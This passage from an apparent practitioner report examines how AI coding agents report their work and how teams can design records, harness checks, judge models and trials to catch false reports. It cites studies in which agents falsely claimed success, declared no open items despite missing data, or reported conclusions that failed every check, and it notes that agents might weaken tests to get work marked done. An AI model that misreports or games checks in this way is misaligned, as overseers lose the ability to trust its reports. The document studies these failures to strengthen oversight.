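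The closest study is Rocchia's *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026). GPT-5.6-sol received 100 synthetic logs, each showing an agent that had run a narrow database query and then a broader one. The tool accepted the broader query but never returned its results, and the user then asked a question that required them. The model had to write an answer and attach a structured record. In one condition, the record had only a list of findings. In another, it had more fields, including a section where the model either listed open items or declared that there were none.

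The model mentioned the missing results for 29 of the 100 logs when the record had an open-items section, and for 5 when it had only findings. In a second run, the counts were 30 and 6. But for 71 logs in the first run and 70 in the second, the model wrote that nothing remained open. It could detect the problem, because it had answered yes for every one of these logs when asked directly whether any call had left data missing.

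The extra section also added no information that the answer beside it lacked. In the second run, all 30 records that mentioned the missing results accompanied answers that mentioned them too. Adding the sentence "Be honest in your response." reduced omissions more than the record did. A judge model found that 73 answers omitted the problem when the tested model saw only the log, 70 when it also had to fill in the open-items record, and 9 when it read the honesty sentence instead. Most answers written with that sentence still used the old data, but with a caveat.

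This test used one model in one scenario. The longer form had nine times as much text as the shorter one, so the open-items section may not explain the whole difference. Rocchia also developed the tool the longer form came from.

In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), a form prevented false reports of success much better than a general instruction to be transparent. People labelled 3,600 replies that six models had written after a tool failed. With ordinary instructions, 22.8% of the replies falsely reported success. The general instruction reduced this to 9.3%, and the form, which had fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action, reduced it to 0.8%. The share of useful replies rose from 74.9% to 98.8%, so the models did not become more accurate just by writing less.

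The two results may differ because one problem was easier to see than the other. A failed tool usually returns an error message that the model can copy into a field, but a query that never returns leaves no message. If that is the reason, a model can fill in fields about errors it has seen, but a program should check for what is missing, such as an unanswered call, an unedited caller or a test that was never run.

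Showing the agent its evidence may not be enough either. *PRIME* (2026) describes a system that records which checks support each of an agent's conclusions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reported unsupported conclusions at a rate of 13.0% when it worked as a plain agent, and 26.7% when it could see the requirements and its own record of checks. In 67 cases it reported a conclusion that had failed every available check. When a program refused any report without the required evidence, the rate fell to zero, as expected from a rule that blocks such reports. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct dates from 2024, but the same rule also lowered the rate by 18.0 and 19.5 percentage points in two other models.

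### Which parts to add first

These results favour starting with fields that a program fills in and with checks that a program enforces. The next table gives one reasonable order for a bug fix that is easy to undo and for a payments service release.

| Order | Part | Bug fix | Payments release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harness log outside the agent's environment | Yes | Yes, and a missing log blocks the release |
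| 2 | Evidence fields for changed files, remaining items and the last test result | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Optional narrative fields, and the user's instructions copied word for word | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Program that sets the task's status from checks chosen in advance | If tests already exist | Yes |
| 5 | Monitor for changes to files, databases and network connections | No | Yes |
| 6 | Second model that reads the log and code and questions the agent before its session closes | No | Yes |
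| 7 | Hash chain with an outside witness | No | If readers distrust whoever stores the log |
| 8 | Person who checks claims against the log | A small random sample | Every claim that decides the release |

The log comes first because most of the later parts depend on it. With the first three parts, the developer in the constructed example would learn about the four callers, the missing tests and the logout problem from about 350 tokens, with no extra model call. They would still miss a weak test or a mistaken reason, but that is probably acceptable for a bug fix because the developer can restore the old code.

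The third part takes almost no extra work, and there is further evidence for copying instructions instead of summarising them. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tracked a restriction, such as a need for approval, as one agent passed work to another. The restriction stayed intact in all 120 handoffs that passed it on directly. Plans that placed a deadline before the restriction, and summaries that left the approval for someone else to get later, weakened it about a third of the time.

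For the payments release, the harness should not mark the work as done until the checks pass, but it should always accept an unfinished handoff with a list of open items. If it didn't, the agent could end its session only by getting the checks to pass, which it might do by weakening the tests. The second model runs after the programmed checks because its judgement is less reliable and it costs more.

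A person still has to decide whether the evidence fits the claim. Yang and colleagues propose a question for each kind of error they found, to be asked before accepting the work. When an agent claims to have finished, the reviewer asks which required outcome it has established and under what conditions. When it reports a test result or a healthy service, the reviewer asks whether that applies to the version about to go live. They suggest most closely checking the claims that determine what someone will merge, deploy or build on.

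### Setting up a trial

To test whether a new format works, a team should give the same model the same tasks and vary only the format. The hosting provider should also stay the same, because results can differ between providers. When Smyth and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash through two providers, it missed 61% of the planted defects with one and 42% with the other. A team that used one provider for the old format and the other for the new one could easily mistake that gap for an effect of the format.

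The team should also assign formats at random, because agents that choose different formats may differ in other ways too. When Smyth and colleagues required or forbade the use of subagents, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 together falsely claimed a complete review in 66% of incomplete runs with delegation and 63% of those without. When the same models could choose whether to delegate, the figures were 56% and 74%, so delegation appeared to make reports more honest.

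The team can run the comparison in two ways. It can start a new session for each format, which shows whether knowing about the form changes how the agent works. Or it can freeze a finished session and ask for the report in each format, as Rocchia did with synthetic logs, which takes less compute and isolates the reporting. Either way, the new format needs to be compared with a form of similar length that lacks the feature under test.

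The team should determine the true state of the work from the log and the final files. For the constructed example, it could hide one caller behind another name, make the test command time out and leave a file unreadable. It should then confirm that each planted problem works as intended. Smyth and colleagues checked that a model reported each defect when it saw only the relevant files, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they repaired it. If a defect depended on several files, they also checked that the model did not report it when any of those files was missing.

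The test should include some sessions with nothing wrong, to reveal false alarms. Rocchia paired every log with a copy in which the query did return. None of the 200 records written for these copies in the first run claimed that data was missing, so the longer form had not simply made the model report more problems.

A trial also has to show whether the records still preserve useful reasons. The team could build a trap that an agent discovers only by trying something, such as a cache that breaks logout in a project whose tests never log anyone out. The team can then count how many agents that hit the trap mention it in their notes, and how many of their successors hit it again.

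Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a broader method in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*. They wrote 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks and gave them to models that had read different records of the same work. Models that read the agents' reports scored 52.0%, those that read everything shown in the terminal scored 73.6%, and those that read the full context, including the agents' reasoning, scored 92.7%.

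In a separate comparison, Xu and colleagues added different summaries to the original reports and scored the answers to questions that a reader couldn't answer by inference. A plain summary raised the score from 1.7% to 3.1%, a structured one to 28.1%, and one targeted at the kinds of information that earlier reports had lost to 60.2%. The targeted summary was more than three times as long as the plain one. When the researchers limited it to about the same length, it scored 11.0%, so a trial that ignores length will make long forms look better than they are. Adding the evidence for an event helped readers answer questions about it, but just mentioning the event did not.

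The team needs to look at several measures together, because each can improve for a bad reason.

| Measure | How to count it | A bad reason for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaims | Claims of finished work that the log contradicts | Notes become vague |
| Undisclosed gaps | Unfinished items missing from the note, using a list fixed in advance | Notes warn about everything |
| Useful reasons kept | Planted lessons that appear in the note | Notes become much longer |
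| Successor success | Tasks that pass tests hidden from both agents | The first agent finished more of the work |
| Tokens | Everything the models read and write, including checks | Successors believe false claims and skip the tests |

KC and Budathoki provide a template for the last two rows, since the successor agents in their study started from identical files and differed only in what they knew about the earlier work. For the reporting measures, Yang and colleagues suggest testing the scoring method on three reports of the same session: one that overstates the work, one that is faithful, and one that hedges everything. In one of their cases, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but for one of them, a chart button, it had only done the preparation. A faithful report would still claim the other six and say that the button was unfinished. A report that withdrew the whole claim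 would contain no falsehood, but a method that scored it higher than the faithful report would reward the agent for hiding real progress.

### Checking the judge model

Deciding whether a note discloses a gap usually requires a judge model, which should see the log as well as the note. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) hid different amounts of the execution record from judge models. On one benchmark, the failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts rose from 24.3% to 31.4% when the share of evidence hidden increased from about a quarter to three-quarters.

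If possible, the test should hide each record's format from the judge. Rocchia removed the field names and gave the judge only the text from each record.

Someone then has to check the judge by hand, separately for each kind of verdict. Rocchia checked 15 verdicts in each of three categories (answers that omitted the missing data, answers that added a caveat, and answers that declined to answer without it). The human checker agreed with 15, 14 and 11 of them, respectively, or 89% overall. But the comparison between the honesty sentence and the open-items form depended on four answers in the last category, and the checker agreed with the judge on only one of those. Agreement in that category fell below the 80% minimum Rocchia had set in advance for each category, so Rocchia drew no conclusion about whether the form had changed the answers.

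### How many runs a trial needs

In OverclaimBench, about 68% of runs were incomplete and about 80% of those had misleading reports. Suppose a team hopes that a new format will reduce the second figure to 60%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of incomplete runs needed for each format:

`n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²`

Here `p₁` is 0.8, `p₂` is 0.6 and `p` is their average, 0.7. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The result is about 82 incomplete runs per format. If 68% of runs are incomplete, the team needs 82 / 0.68, or about 121 runs per format. Detecting a smaller fall, from 80% to 70%, takes about 294 incomplete runs per format, so the team needs about 433 runs per format.

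The formula treats every run as independent, but 121 runs of one task would show only how the format works on that task. It is better to spread the runs over many tasks and test both formats on each one.

A more serious problem with comparing only incomplete runs is that the format may change how many runs are incomplete. Suppose that with the old format, 68 of 100 runs are incomplete and 54 of those (79%) have misleading reports. The new format has a field for unread files, and agents become more willing to stop early and fill it in. Now 90 of 100 runs are incomplete, and in all 22 of the additional ones the agent discloses that it stopped early. The misleading share falls to 54 of 90, or 60%, which looks like the improvement the team hoped for. But users still receive 54 misleading reports, and 22 more reviews are unfinished.

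The opposite error is also possible. When Smyth and colleagues required delegation, misleading reports rose as a share of incomplete runs but fell from 46.0% to 30.5% of all runs.

A trial should therefore report both rates, along with the number of incomplete runs. In the planned trial, a fall from 80% to 60% of incomplete runs would be a fall from 54% to 41% of all runs, if the format doesn't change how many runs are incomplete. Detecting that smaller fall takes about 211 runs for each format, so a careful team would plan for that many instead of 121.

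Tests on frozen sessions can need fewer runs because each session serves as its own comparison. In Rocchia's first run, the two forms gave different results on 24 logs, and the open-items form did better on all 24. If the forms were equally good, a result this one-sided would happen about once in eight million attempts, as often as 24 coin flips all landing the same way. In the comparison with the honesty sentence, results differed on only four logs. Four coin flips all land the same way one time in eight, so even four accurate verdicts would have proved little.

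### Spot checks in everyday use

Few teams will run a trial for every change to a form, but any team can check a sample of claims against the log. If 10% of claims are false, a random check of 20 has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding at least one false claim. If a check of 60 claims finds no errors, the true rate is probably below about 5%, since a higher rate would produce at least one error in at least 95% of such samples. Dividing 3 by the number of claims checked gives a quick estimate of this limit. Even at a 5% rate, about one in five notes with four claims each would contain a false claim.

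The claims should come from different notes, because errors cluster. Of the 435 reports that Yang and colleagues annotated, 273 had no unfaithful claims that they could identify, 62 had one, and 57 had three or more. A reviewer who checks 20 claims from only two notes may happen to pick two without errors. Reviewers could also check whole notes. If about 37% of notes contain an unfaithful claim, as in that sample, a reviewer who checks five at random will find at least one such note 90% of the time.

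Checking a sample of claims can't reveal what the notes leave out, so the reviewer should also pick some requested items and failed commands at random and look for them in the notes.

### Signs that a record has stopped working

The clearest warning is a field in which agents never report a problem. If "open items" is empty in almost every note, the team should count the sessions whose logs contain an unanswered call or a failed final test, and compare that count with the number of notes that list an open item. Checking the form alone won't reveal the fault. In Rocchia's experiment, every false declaration that nothing was open had the correct format, and 69 of the 71 in the first run also passed the tool's own rules.

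Fields that a program fills in can fail in the same way. A test field may read "passed" for months because the harness reads the exit code of the wrong command. The team can catch this by occasionally running a session with a test that is certain to fail and checking whether the field changes.

Other signs appear only over time. If false claims become rarer but developers keep finding unfinished work, agents may have stopped overclaiming and started leaving gaps undisclosed. If "not checked" disappears from the notes, someone may have started treating it as a failure. When a program often rejects attempts to mark tasks as done, the team should look at what the agents do next, and a person should review any case where an agent responds by editing the tests.
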